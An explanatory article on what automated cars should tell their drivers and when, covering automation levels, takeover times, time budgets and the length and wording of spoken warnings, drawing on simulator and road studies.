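# What an automated car should tell its driver, and when

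## What is the car deciding when it speaks to its driver?

Cars that drive themselves part of the time send their drivers messages through chimes, lit symbols, seat vibrations, and sometimes short spoken sentences. Software has to choose each message and when to send it, using uncertain information about what the driver has seen or is thinking about. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tested such messages for more than a decade. Their results depend heavily on what the automation leaves the driver to do.

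### What each level leaves the person to do

Engineers sort driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (all driving, everywhere). SAE International, an association of engineers, and ISO, the international standards body, define them in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter here.

At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in when something goes wrong. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, summarizes the driver's job in *Levels of Automation* as "you drive, you monitor".

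At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions, such as dense motorway traffic. The driver may read or watch a video, but must resume driving when the car issues a takeover request. The SAE and ISO definition requires the car to keep driving for at least several seconds after that request. In one of its worked examples, a radar sensor fails, and the car issues the request, slows down, and drives on while the driver gets ready.

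Level 4, high automation, removes the driver's duty to take over. The car drives itself within set limits, for instance inside one city centre, and the people inside are passengers. If a system fails, the car might put on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and call for help.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), many private cars in the United States already have driver-support features, while cars that need little or no human driving run mostly as services in selected cities. NHTSA notes that consumers cannot yet buy a Level 4 car.

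A level on the scale belongs to the feature that is switched on, so one car can change levels during a trip, and its messages should change when it does. The level also describes the role that engineers expect the person to play, not what the person is actually doing. A Level 2 driver who has stopped looking at the road is still responsible for supervising it, so the car cannot tell from its level whether anyone is watching.

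The message "Obstacle ahead" serves a different purpose at each level of automation. A Level 2 driver is supervising the car and is already responsible for the obstacle, so the message points to something they should be watching and lets them check the car's picture of the road against their own. A Level 3 driver may be reading and doesn't have to watch for the obstacle. If the car can deal with it, the driver may ignore the message. If the car can't, the message is useful only if it gets the driver back to the wheel in time. A Level 4 passenger can do nothing about the obstacle, so the message serves as an explanation for the braking. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, a research review by Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024), makes a similar distinction. It argues that a car that may hand back control needs to be transparent to support the handover, while a car at the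 highest levels of automation needs to be transparent mainly for trust and comfort.

### Situation awareness and workload

To act well, a driver needs situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined as perceiving what is around you, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. For example, a driver might notice brake lights, realise that a queue is forming, and expect their own car to slow. But they might also see the brake lights without understanding what they mean or anticipating what will happen.

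Experimenters often measure situation awareness by freezing a driving simulator and asking questions. *Conversational voice agents are preferred and lead to better driving performance*, a Virginia Tech study of spoken messages at Level 3, used this method. The simulator paused twice in each drive, and each time the driver was asked six multiple-choice questions, two each on perceiving, understanding and anticipating.

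Automation tends to reduce this awareness. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (Arabian, Goodridge and Merat, 2025) reviews earlier work on Level 2 driving with hands off the wheel, in which drivers looked around more widely, spent less time looking at the centre of the road and looked less often at places where danger might appear. A well-chosen message can give drivers some of the information they missed.

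Taking in a message also uses some of the driver's limited mental capacity. Workload is how much of that capacity the current tasks take up. *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving*, a review, defines the closely related term cognitive load as the amount of information that working memory must hold and operate on at one time. According to the review, an overloaded driver responds less effectively, and a takeover request can itself add to the load.

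Arabian and colleagues build on a classic experiment that illustrates how narrow attention is. Francis Colavita asked people to press one key when they heard a tone and another when they saw a light. When the two came together, people pressed the light key almost every time. A driver is watching a moving road, so they may well miss a spoken word that arrives at the same instant as a striking sight.

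Speech leaves the driver's eyes free, which is why designers like it for cars, but it still occupies the mind. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), a study of when a car's voice assistant should speak, cites earlier experiments in which in-car voice systems measurably distracted people. Speech also takes time to hear. At the speaking rate Arabian and colleagues use, 150 words a minute, "Obstacle ahead" lasts 0.8 seconds and "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" lasts 2.8 seconds.

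### Action, reason and instruction

Those two sentences come from an early and much-cited experiment. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) gave drivers a simulated car that braked by itself in emergencies. When it braked, some drivers heard an action message, "Car is braking", which says what the car is doing. Others heard a reason message, "Obstacle ahead", which says why. A third group heard both, and a control group heard nothing. An instruction message, such as "Change to the left lane", tells the driver what to do, which neither of the other kinds does.

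Researchers have not settled on names for these kinds of message. Koo and colleagues call the action message "how". *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), an experiment in which people watched videos of automated driving, calls it "what", as with "Braking" in "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The Virginia Tech researchers use "what will" for recommendations to the driver. A reader moving between papers can easily misinterpret a "what" message.

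The kinds of message support different parts of situation awareness. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, match the action message to perceiving and the reason message to understanding. An instruction message may support neither. That saves time when the instruction is right, but a driver told only "change to the left lane" can't quickly tell when it is wrong.

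The same word can be an instruction in one case and a reason in another. Arabian and colleagues had a voice say "Left" to drivers who were about to find their lane blocked. In one drive it was in effect an instruction to steer left, because the left lane was free. In the other it meant that the hazard was on the left, which was a reason to steer right. A driver who confused the two meanings would steer into a lorry.

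Wording can change what drivers do even when there is more time. The US Federal Highway Administration ran a simulator study with 96 drivers, half of them in cars with Level 3 automation (*Lane-Change Response to Infrastructure Warning About Lane Closure*, 2025). Drivers who received information about a lane closure tended to start changing lanes sooner after passing the roadside sign than drivers who received an instruction.

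### Four choices, and what they depend on

Before every possible message, the car's software makes four choices, whether or not its designers thought of them separately.

The car first decides whether to speak at all. Designers easily overlook this decision because reporting a detected event feels like the safe option. Atakishiyev and colleagues organise the design problem around what to explain, to whom, when and how, but they observe that drivers and passengers do not always need an explanation.

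If the car does speak, it can state an action, a reason, an instruction or some mixture. Many takeover requests are mixtures, such as the Virginia Tech car's "Take over immediately. Road construction ahead."

The car also decides when to speak. Koo and colleagues distinguish "feedforward", a message ahead of the event, from "feedback", a message that explains the event afterwards. Separately from this choice, a car can hold a finished message until a better moment.

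The last choice is how much detail to give. In the Virginia Tech study, the plain version of the voice said "This is a two-way stop." At the same junction, the conversational version announced the stop and added that the car was waiting for others to go first. Excluding takeover requests, the plain messages averaged 1.09 seconds and the conversational ones 1.97.

The right choices depend on how much time there is, what the driver already knows and can see, and how much attention the driver has to spare. Time limits everything else, since a reason that takes three seconds to hear is no use to a driver who has only two seconds to react. A message also adds little if the driver already knows what it says. Hamid and colleagues give the example of a car stopping for a pedestrian, where a passenger who is watching the road can probably see the reason but one who is looking at a phone may miss it.

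One camera pointed at the driver's eyes can't reliably show both what the driver sees and how much attention they have to spare, because one often doesn't indicate the other. A driver merging in heavy rain has a full view of the road but no attention to spare, while one gazing idly out of the side window has plenty to spare but has missed the brake lights in front.

### Three situations

Three situations will serve as test cases for the research.

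**Situation A.** A Level 3 car is travelling at 120 km/h when it meets an obstacle that it cannot handle, 7 seconds or about 233 metres ahead. Those 7 seconds are the time budget, the time from the takeover request until the car reaches the point it cannot handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, classes a budget of 8 seconds or less as highly urgent. The takeover requests in the Virginia Tech study lasted 2.64 seconds on average. A request of that length would take up more than a third of the budget, and the car would travel 88 metres in that time, although a driver can start moving before the request ends. Whether 7 seconds is enough depends on how long people take to resume control, which varies a great deal.

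**Situation B.** The car slows gently for traffic ahead, and the driver doesn't need to act. A supervising driver at Level 2 has probably seen the traffic. A Level 3 driver reading a book has felt the car slow and may wonder why. Saying nothing can leave the driver a little uneasy or with a small gap in their picture of the road, but a message would be a small interruption, repeated at every queue.

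**Situation C.** A non-urgent message, such as a route change, is ready while the driver is occupied. A Level 2 driver might be dealing with a cut-in, where another car squeezes into the gap in front. This will be over in a few seconds, but until then the driver needs to give the road full attention. A Level 3 driver might instead be absorbed in a video. Nothing dangerous is happening, but there may be no natural pause for a long time. Hamid and colleagues built this difference into their experiment with two phone tasks, one regularly interrupted by advertisements and the other a continuous video with no planned breaks.

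### Where the evidence comes from

Most experiments on these situations use driving simulators, because putting a real obstacle in front of a driver who is reading at 120 km/h would be dangerous. Koo and colleagues' simulator could not press drivers into their seatbelts, so the researchers played a braking sound and pushed back on the pedal. In a real car the driver feels the braking, which probably makes the message "Car is braking" more redundant than it was in the simulator. All 64 drivers were also students aged 18 to 27, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

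Participants in simulators also know that something is about to happen. The Virginia Tech drivers had to take over four times in each drive of about seven minutes. Arabian and colleagues' drivers went through 48 trials, each with four seconds of automated driving before the screens went grey and the next hazard arrived. A driver after an uneventful hour on a motorway may well be slower to respond. Liang and colleagues warn that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

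Other evidence comes from passengers. In Hamid and colleagues' study, 41 people wearing headsets sat in the front passenger seat of a virtual Level 4 car and rated how appropriate and how interrupting its messages were. Their ratings are good evidence about passengers, but they cannot show whether a message the passengers preferred not to hear would have made a driver who might have to take over safer. *Conversational voice agents are preferred and lead to better driving performance*, the Virginia Tech paper, also argues that findings from full automation do not transfer widely to Level 3, where a distraction that would only annoy a passenger can delay a driver who has to act.

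## How much time does a driver need to take back control?

The Level 3 driver in Situation A has 7 seconds before the car reaches the obstacle. Whether that is enough depends partly on what counts as being back in control. A driver can have both hands on the wheel and still not know whether the next lane is free.

### From the request to stable driving

A driver who is playing a game on a tablet when the takeover request sounds has to look up, put the tablet down, take hold of the wheel and get a foot to the pedals. They also have to work out what is wrong and decide whether to brake or steer. In *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues describe physical, visual and mental processes that run at the same time, so the slowest one holds up the rest. The slowest can be a physical one. They point out that a driver who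 is eating may know what to do before finding somewhere to put the food.

In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed each step of taking back control. Sixty people aged 20 to 76 drove in a motorway simulator. For most of them, the car drove itself at 120 km/h and then asked them to take over. One group only had to watch the road, another read newspaper articles on a tablet, and a third played Tetris, which the researchers picked because it is hard to put down. A fourth group drove manually throughout and received a warning at the same points. The table gives the time by which 90% of the Tetris players had taken each step.

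| Step after the takeover request | Time by which 90% had done it |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 s |
| First glances at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

A car at 120 km/h covers 33 metres every second, so the slower players travelled 233 to 267 metres before they switched off the automation. The later glances suggest some of them were driving before they knew what was beside them or how fast they were going. Drivers who had only been watching the road were much quicker, and 90% of them had their hands on the wheel after about 2.5 seconds.

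Automation accounts for only part of those 12 to 15 seconds. Manual drivers also needed time to make the same glances, and the distracted drivers took up to 5 seconds longer. The distracted drivers could also react before they had a full picture of the traffic. When a hazard appeared right after the takeover request, they braked as promptly as the manual drivers and then drove a little more slowly.

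Most researchers report takeover time, which runs from the request to take over until the driver's first deliberate steering or pedal input. They usually count an input as deliberate once the driver turns the wheel 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal 10%. Takeover time is easy to measure, but it is a weak sign of readiness because a startled driver can brake without understanding the situation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake and then did nothing else to avoid a collision.

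Their own paper covers what happens after the first input. They pooled 704 takeovers from two simulator experiments in which drivers played a puzzle game on a phone while the car drove through a city. Steering settled about 8 seconds after the driver took over, and speed after 8 to 10 seconds. Heart rate took longer than 10 seconds, and skin conductance, a sign of stress, was still changing when the measurements ended. Some of the unsettled steering was due to the route, since one takeover in each drive led into a lane change at a complicated junction and another into parking. Even so, other researchers have found longer times. Gruden and colleagues cite work by Kim and others, who asked drivers to say "stable" once they felt fully in control, which took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds in three experiments.

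### How long the first input takes

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Much of that range comes from what the experimenters asked people to do, so the figures near its ends don't show what a typical driver can do. In one experiment near the bottom, participants had to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In the experiment at the top, the car counted down from 60 seconds, so nobody had a reason to hurry.

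Times recorded on real roads tend to be shorter. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019), in *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed 1,143 takeovers in the cars of four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ran from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds in their 2026 review. Some real-road times come from test vehicles. California requires companies that test automated cars on its public roads to report each time a person takes control, and the early reports had to include how long the person took (*Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time*, 2019). Test drivers are probably watching the car closely, so their times are better evidence about an attentive supervisor than about someone who is reading.

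A 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues compared time budgets of 5 and 7 seconds, and many later experimenters adopted 7. According to the review by Liang and colleagues, drivers travelling at 120 km/h took over in 2.10 seconds on average when they had 5 seconds and 2.89 seconds when they had 7. The faster responses were not better, as drivers with short budgets tend to brake or steer violently and choose braking more often. After taking over, drivers had 2.90 seconds left to deal with the obstacle on the shorter budget and 4.11 on the longer, so they used 0.79 of their 2 extra seconds to get ready and had the other 1.21 for the manoeuvre. Gold's group found that drivers still had low situation awareness with 7 seconds.

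Those drivers all had to take over in a hurry, but many real takeovers will be planned, for instance when the car approaches its motorway exit. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested this calmer case with 26 drivers, who either monitored the car or read a newspaper until it signalled them to resume driving. They took substantially longer than drivers in the published emergency experiments, and those who were reading were slower and varied more in their times. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, as The Irish Times reported in *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*.

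The slowest driver took 25.7 seconds but had no reason to rush, so might still have avoided an obstacle 7 seconds away. If a car allowed 7 seconds for a planned exit without telling the driver about the limit, some people would not take back control in time.

### Why the mean is a poor design target

Most drivers take back control fairly quickly, but a few take much longer, so takeover times are right-skewed. In 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12% higher than the median, the time by which half of the drivers had taken over.

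An example shows how many people the mean leaves out. One experiment in Liang and colleagues' review had older drivers reading when the request came. They took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.84 seconds. Suppose that the individual times followed a log-normal curve, the skewed shape that fitted Zhang and colleagues' collection of averages better than a bell curve did. Then:

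- half of the drivers would respond within 4.0 seconds;
- about four in ten would need longer than the 4.33-second mean;
- about one in twelve would need longer than 7 seconds;
- one in twenty would need longer than 7.8 seconds.

A car that allowed only the mean time would give four in ten drivers too little time to take back control, even before counting the time they need to steer round an obstacle. The test was not urgent, so some of the slow drivers could have moved faster under pressure. The skew would remain, though, and it gets worse as conditions get harder. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82.

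Published averages also leave out some of the worst cases, because a driver who never responds has no takeover time to include. Zhang and colleagues add that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and they warn against using their averages to decide how much time is safe to give drivers. Stanton said in The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* that the challenge for designers is "accommodating the full range of response times".

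### What makes takeovers slower

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which is a fairer test than comparing results from different laboratories. The table shows the average differences.

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request* | +1.19 s |
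| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Looking at a hands-free task, such as a mounted screen | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

Holding something delays a driver's takeover far more than looking at something does. The researchers say this is because moving the arms from the task to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest that a mounted screen could be safer.

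Drivers were one second faster the second time they took back control, and in 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through more than one condition. In Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, a request came every 30 to 45 seconds. Someone who has not had to take over in months will be closer to a first-time participant, so the published average times are probably too short for them.

Age has a less consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference, even in experiments that compared people in their early twenties with people of about 70. Older people have slower reactions, but the researchers suggest that they may drive more cautiously and take over promptly even when they don't need to. They may also get less absorbed in other tasks. Results vary between experiments, though. In one that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds to take over,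 and younger ones took 3.61.

Sleepiness is harder to study, and the eyes-closed result comes from few experiments. Sleepiness also complicates the advice on other tasks, because reading a book may keep drivers awake even though it delays getting their hands back on the wheel. In early results from a follow-up to their Tetris experiment, Kuehn and colleagues found that drivers with nothing to do couldn't stay alert during long automated drives, even when they had slept normally.

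Several of these conditions can apply at once. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each condition multiplies the expected time. The model starts from 2.15 seconds for an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible request, a hands-free visual task and no traffic to consider. A handheld device multiplies that by 1.26, and having to consider other road users multiplies it by 1.20. A driver holding a phone in traffic would need 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 = 3.25 seconds on average.

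### Drivers with more time take more time

The time budget is one of the strongest influences on takeover time. Across experiments with budgets from 3 to 30 seconds, McDonald and colleagues found that each extra second of budget added about 0.27 seconds to takeover time. Gold's group had earlier estimated 0.33 seconds for budgets between 5 and 7.8 seconds. Drivers of ordinary cars behave similarly in rear-end emergencies, acting 0.2 to 0.3 seconds later for each extra second they have.

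Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can take over from how fast they want to. Drivers who have time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat first. A longer takeover time can therefore mean a better takeover, and the researchers argue that a low average should not necessarily be a design target. They would rather engineers gave drivers more time, for example with longer-range sensors.

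Giving drivers more time is still worthwhile, because they delay acting by only about a quarter of the extra time. If a car gives its driver 10 seconds instead of 7, the driver will probably take about 0.8 seconds longer to act and have about 2.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre.

### The time-budget formula

In their review, Liang and colleagues turn this into a rule for the car:

**time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer**

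The takeover buffer is the time between the driver's first deliberate input and the point the car cannot handle. It gives the driver time to brake or change lanes, allows for errors in the car's prediction, and reduces panic.

To estimate both parts, Liang and colleagues took the time budgets recommended by ten experiments and subtracted the drivers' takeover times. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds. That gives a budget of 8.65 seconds, or 288 metres at 120 km/h. The car covers the first 88 metres before the driver takes over, and the remaining 200 metres are for dealing with the obstacle. Situation A has only 233 metres, which is 55 metres too short.

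The figure is less certain than it looks. The buffer is what remains of each recommended budget after subtracting the takeover time, so adding that time back gives the average of the ten recommendations. One of these, at 15 seconds, is far longer than the rest, and without it the average falls to 7.9 seconds. The figure is also likely to err in the other direction, because in eight of the ten experiments the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one the researchers tried. Drivers might have done better with more time than they were given.

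The formula becomes more useful when the driver is not average. The table keeps the 6-second buffer and changes the driver.

| Driver | Takeover time | Budget needed | Distance at 120 km/h | Buffer left in Situation A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average in the ten experiments | 2.65 s | 8.65 s | 288 m | 4.35 s |
| Holding a phone in traffic, from Zhang and colleagues' model | 3.25 s | 9.25 s | 308 m | 3.75 s |
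| Slow Tetris player, from Kuehn and colleagues | 8 s | 14 s | 467 m | None |

Within 8 seconds, the upper end of the range, 90% of the Tetris players had switched off the automation, which was usually when they began to drive. In Situation A, a driver who took 8 seconds would reach the obstacle a second before switching off the automation, unless the car acted first.

Gruden and colleagues argue for a longer budget for the average driver too, one that covers both the takeover time and the 8 to 10 seconds that drivers need to settle, or roughly 11 to 13 seconds in total. Some carmakers already allow more than the usual 7 seconds. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 333 metres. Regulations also set minimum times.

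### When a request comes too early

Liang and colleagues see several drawbacks to a car asking the driver to take over as early as possible. A driver who looks up and sees an empty road may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it, which is dangerous if the hazard is real. The driver also has to drive a stretch of road that the car could have managed. Past a certain point, extra time stops making the takeover safer, because drivers can only use so much of it.

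One hypothesis is that takeovers improve as the time budget grows and then slowly get worse, in an upside-down U. The improvement is well supported, but the evidence for the decline is thin and partly contradictory. Wan and Wu, whose experiment went up to 60 seconds, judged 10 seconds acceptable. Yin and Pan found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. Tanshi and Söffker found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Their result is a reason to doubt any single number, even for the same driver in the same car.

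### Budgets that adapt to the driver

With an adaptive time budget, the car predicts for each takeover how long this driver will need in this traffic, adds a buffer, and issues the request that far ahead. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, ran a simulator experiment to find out how long the buffer should be. Each of the 57 drivers made nine takeovers at 100 km/h, always with 7 seconds to avoid a collision scene ahead. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of the memory tasks they gave the drivers.

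Nobody crashed, but in heavier traffic drivers braked harder, came closer to the obstacle and felt less safe. Harder memory tasks also made drivers feel more at risk, though they didn't significantly change how hard drivers braked or steered. Safety and the drivers' own ratings were both best with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds.

That finding is hard to interpret because the researchers didn't vary the buffer. Every driver had 7 seconds, so a driver with a 6-second buffer was one who had responded in 1 second. Longer buffers may help, or quick drivers may just be good at takeovers. The result also can't show that buffers stop being useful beyond 6 seconds, since hardly anyone could have had a longer one. An experiment by Li and others, which the paper cites, offered drivers buffers of 3, 4, 5 or 6 seconds, and they liked 4 best.

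The researchers also asked drivers how much more or less time they would have liked, and most wanted more than 7 seconds. They used the answers to derive a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. This gives the average driver, with a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, a budget of 9.0 seconds. It gives the slow Tetris player 13.3 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 443 metres.

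The rule's estimates were closer to the drivers' stated preferences than a fixed 7 seconds, with an average error 13% smaller. The drivers had mostly asked for more than 7 seconds, so a longer fixed budget might also have done better. The researchers acknowledge that no participant drove with an adaptive budget. The main reason to adapt the budget is that takeover times vary widely, which is well established. There is much less evidence that a car can predict them well enough to help.

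### Informing first, warning later

A car can also split the alert in two to give the driver more notice without making them take over sooner. The first message tells the driver that a takeover is coming and requires no immediate action. The second is the takeover request itself.

The results on single requests suggest why an early notice might work. Handheld devices add more than a second to the takeover, and an early notice lets the driver put the device away before the request comes. Drivers who can anticipate a request also respond about half a second faster. Kuehn and colleagues recommend a cascade of warnings so that the driver notices the request and can tell how urgent it is.

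The gap between the two messages needs tuning. Liang and colleagues' paper on adaptive budgets describes a 2025 experiment by Zhang, Zhang and others (a different group from the one behind the 129-study analysis) in which drivers did best with a 7-second gap. They understood the situation well, took over well and were satisfied. With a 9-second gap, they paid more attention to their other task, apparently because drivers who hear nothing more for a while go back to what they were doing.

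A monitoring request prompts a Level 3 driver to watch the road because they may need to take over soon. The car keeps driving, and the driver supervises it as they would a Level 2 system. If the problem goes away, the driver can go back to what they were doing.

Kuehn and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much time a monitoring request could save. It took about 2.5 seconds for 90% of the drivers who were watching the road to get their hands on the wheel, and 6 to 7 seconds for 90% of the Tetris players. The difference is about four seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels about 130 metres. A real monitoring request would probably save less, because the drivers in the faster group had been watching the road throughout the drive, while someone who has just looked up from a game still has to take in the traffic situation. The car would also have to send such requests whenever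 it was unsure, so many of them would not be followed by a takeover.

Both methods depend on the car identifying the problem early. A 7-second notice followed by a 7-second time budget requires 14 seconds, or 467 metres at 120 km/h. That is realistic for a motorway exit or for roadworks marked on a map, but not for the obstacle in Situation A, which the car detects from only 233 metres away.

The car can still gain time there by braking. A time budget assumes that the car keeps its present speed. If it slows by 2 metres per second every second, which is fairly gentle, it takes 10 seconds instead of 7 to reach the obstacle and arrives at 48 km/h. Braking at about 2.4 metres per second every second would stop it just short. The car in Kuehn and colleagues' simulator kept control until the driver took over, braked for obstacles when it had to, and stopped if nobody responded within 10 seconds,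 which some drivers needed it to do.

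## What should the car say when only seconds remain?

A spoken message uses up some of the seconds a driver needs to take over. *Human Factors Design Guidance for Driver-Vehicle Interfaces* (Campbell, Brown and colleagues, 2016), a manual for NHTSA, recommends speaking warnings at 150 to 200 words a minute, or 2.5 to 3.3 words a second, and using the fastest rate for imminent collisions.

### How many words fit

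The car can talk for as long as the time budget minus the driver's takeover time and the takeover buffer. Liang and colleagues reported averages of 2.65 seconds for the takeover and 6.00 seconds for the buffer. The table uses those figures and also includes results for a 3-second buffer. Drivers had roughly 3 seconds left in experiments with 5-second budgets, which is closer to a bare minimum than a target.

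| Time budget | Time for speech with a 6 s buffer | Words | Time for speech with a 3 s buffer | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| 7 s | None | 0 | 1.35 s | 3–4 |
| 10 s | 1.35 s | 3–4 | 4.35 s | 10–14 |

The seven-word message "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes 2.1 seconds to say even at 200 words a minute, and a car at 120 km/h travels 70 metres in that time. The message fits only if the driver has 10 seconds and the car gives up half of the recommended buffer. "Obstacle ahead" takes 0.6 to 0.8 seconds and fits whenever there is any time for speech.

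These figures describe an average driver, and a slightly slower one has less time to listen. In the simulator experiment *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to react. With that reaction time and a 6-second buffer, a 10-second budget leaves time for two words.

Two seconds is too short for any takeover request, since the average driver would reach the obstacle before touching the controls. The 2-second case is more relevant to a Level 2 driver who is already watching the road and needs a collision warning. Drivers on real roads took over in 1.14 seconds on average, which would leave 0.86 seconds. They need all of that time for braking, so they would have to hear any spoken words while they acted.

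The calculation is strict because it assumes that drivers wait for the message to end, when many start moving at the first sound. But listening while acting can also slow them down. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Walch and others in which drivers took hold of the steering wheel significantly later when an explanation played alongside the takeover request.

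If drivers do act before the message ends, word order matters. In "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", the word "obstacle" comes sixth, so it starts 1.5 to 2 seconds into the message. A driver who stopped listening after one second would learn only that the car was braking, which they could already feel.

### Faster speech and fewer words

Designers could save time by speeding up the voice. In *Attention Demand of IVIS Auditory Displays*, an on-road study, 24 drivers listened to speech at 225 words a minute without understanding less or driving worse, but they were doing tasks such as choosing the quickest route, not responding to an emergency. *Development of Guidelines for In-Vehicle Information Presentation*, which tested 16 drivers on the road, favoured a normal rate over a fast one. Faster speech would save little time anyway, because the seven-word sentence still lasts 1.9 seconds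 at 225 words a minute.

Cutting words from a spoken warning saves less time than the word count suggests. Gundappa and colleagues tested spoken takeover requests on people supervising a simulated drone that mostly flew itself. "The drone is flying in strong wind at a very high altitude" has 12 words and lasted 3.2 seconds. "Strong wind! High altitude!" has four words but still lasted 2.1 seconds. Most of the words removed were short ones such as "is", "in" and "a". Engineers should therefore time the recording instead of relying on a word count.

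The researchers expected the fragments to be quicker and perhaps easier to process, but people who heard them were neither faster nor more accurate. The experiment may have allowed too much time to show a benefit. It set aside 10 seconds for the request and then up to 7 more for the response, so shortening the message by one second did little to reduce time pressure. People did choose the right solution more often when they heard the reason and also saw the relevant icons, such as wind speed and altitude, light up on the display. Lighting each icon only when the voice mentioned it made responses slower.

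Campbell and colleagues limit the warning for an imminent collision to one word. They suggest "Danger" and advise against "Vehicle stopped ahead". For a less urgent caution, they allow up to four pieces of information, such as "Vehicle ahead—slow down". "Danger" doesn't include an action, a reason or an instruction, so it works much like an alarm tone that drivers already understand.

A long message is reasonable when the driver has plenty of time. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* studied people in a simulator who had been asleep in a reclined seat. A voice used 15 words to ask them to take over and warn them that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. At 150 to 200 words a minute, the message takes 4.5 to 6 seconds, which is a modest share of 30 seconds but most of the 7 seconds in Situation A.

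Even one word takes longer to act on than to hear. In *Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2025), 17 people played a computer game in which they had to collect coins of the colour named on the screen. They took 2.58 seconds on average to respond, and the researchers conclude that people need about 3 seconds to process a simple explanation. That figure is hard to apply to a car because the coins appeared at random in three lanes, so the average probably includes some waiting for the right coin. In a simpler task, in which each colour stood for an arrow key, the average ranged from 1.2 seconds for one key to 3.16 for another.

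### Action and reason messages in emergency braking

In the study by Koo and colleagues, four groups of 16 students heard the action message, the reason message, both or neither. Each student spent about half an hour driving a simulated 12-kilometre route through a city, suburbs and a highway. The students steered and controlled the speed themselves, and the car braked for them only when something like debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. Any message played about one second before the car braked.

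At 150 words a minute, the voice would have reached only the third word of "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" when the brakes came on, so students in that group would have heard the reason while the car was already slowing.

The researchers recorded collisions, speeding, missed traffic lights, missed stop signs, driving time and how often the car ran over the edge of the road. Only the number of times the car ran over the edge differed significantly between the groups. It was highest among students who heard only the action message, at 2.81 on average, and lowest among those who heard both messages, at 1.06. Among students who heard no action message, hearing the reason made no difference.

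Koo and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor steering after "Car is braking". Hearing that the car is acting may lead drivers to feel that it is in charge, so they become passive even about the steering, which is still their job. Without a reason, the message also leaves them wondering why the car is braking.

However, students who heard both messages reported the most negative feelings, and the researchers suggest they had too much to process at once. Students who heard only the reason were the least anxious. Those who heard a reason, with or without the action, also rated the car more highly on a measure that included how helpful and reliable it seemed. Koo and colleagues recommend giving both messages when safety is critical and the reason alone when it isn't.

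The paper's statistics contain some slips. The researchers asked students how anxious, annoyed and frustrated they had felt, each on a scale from 1 to 10. They write that they averaged the three ratings and reversed them, so that a higher score meant more positive feelings. But the group described as least positive scored 15.57 and the most positive scored 11.75, and neither average could exceed 10. The figures make sense if they are sums of the original ratings, where a higher total means worse feelings. In that case the conclusion about feelings still stands.

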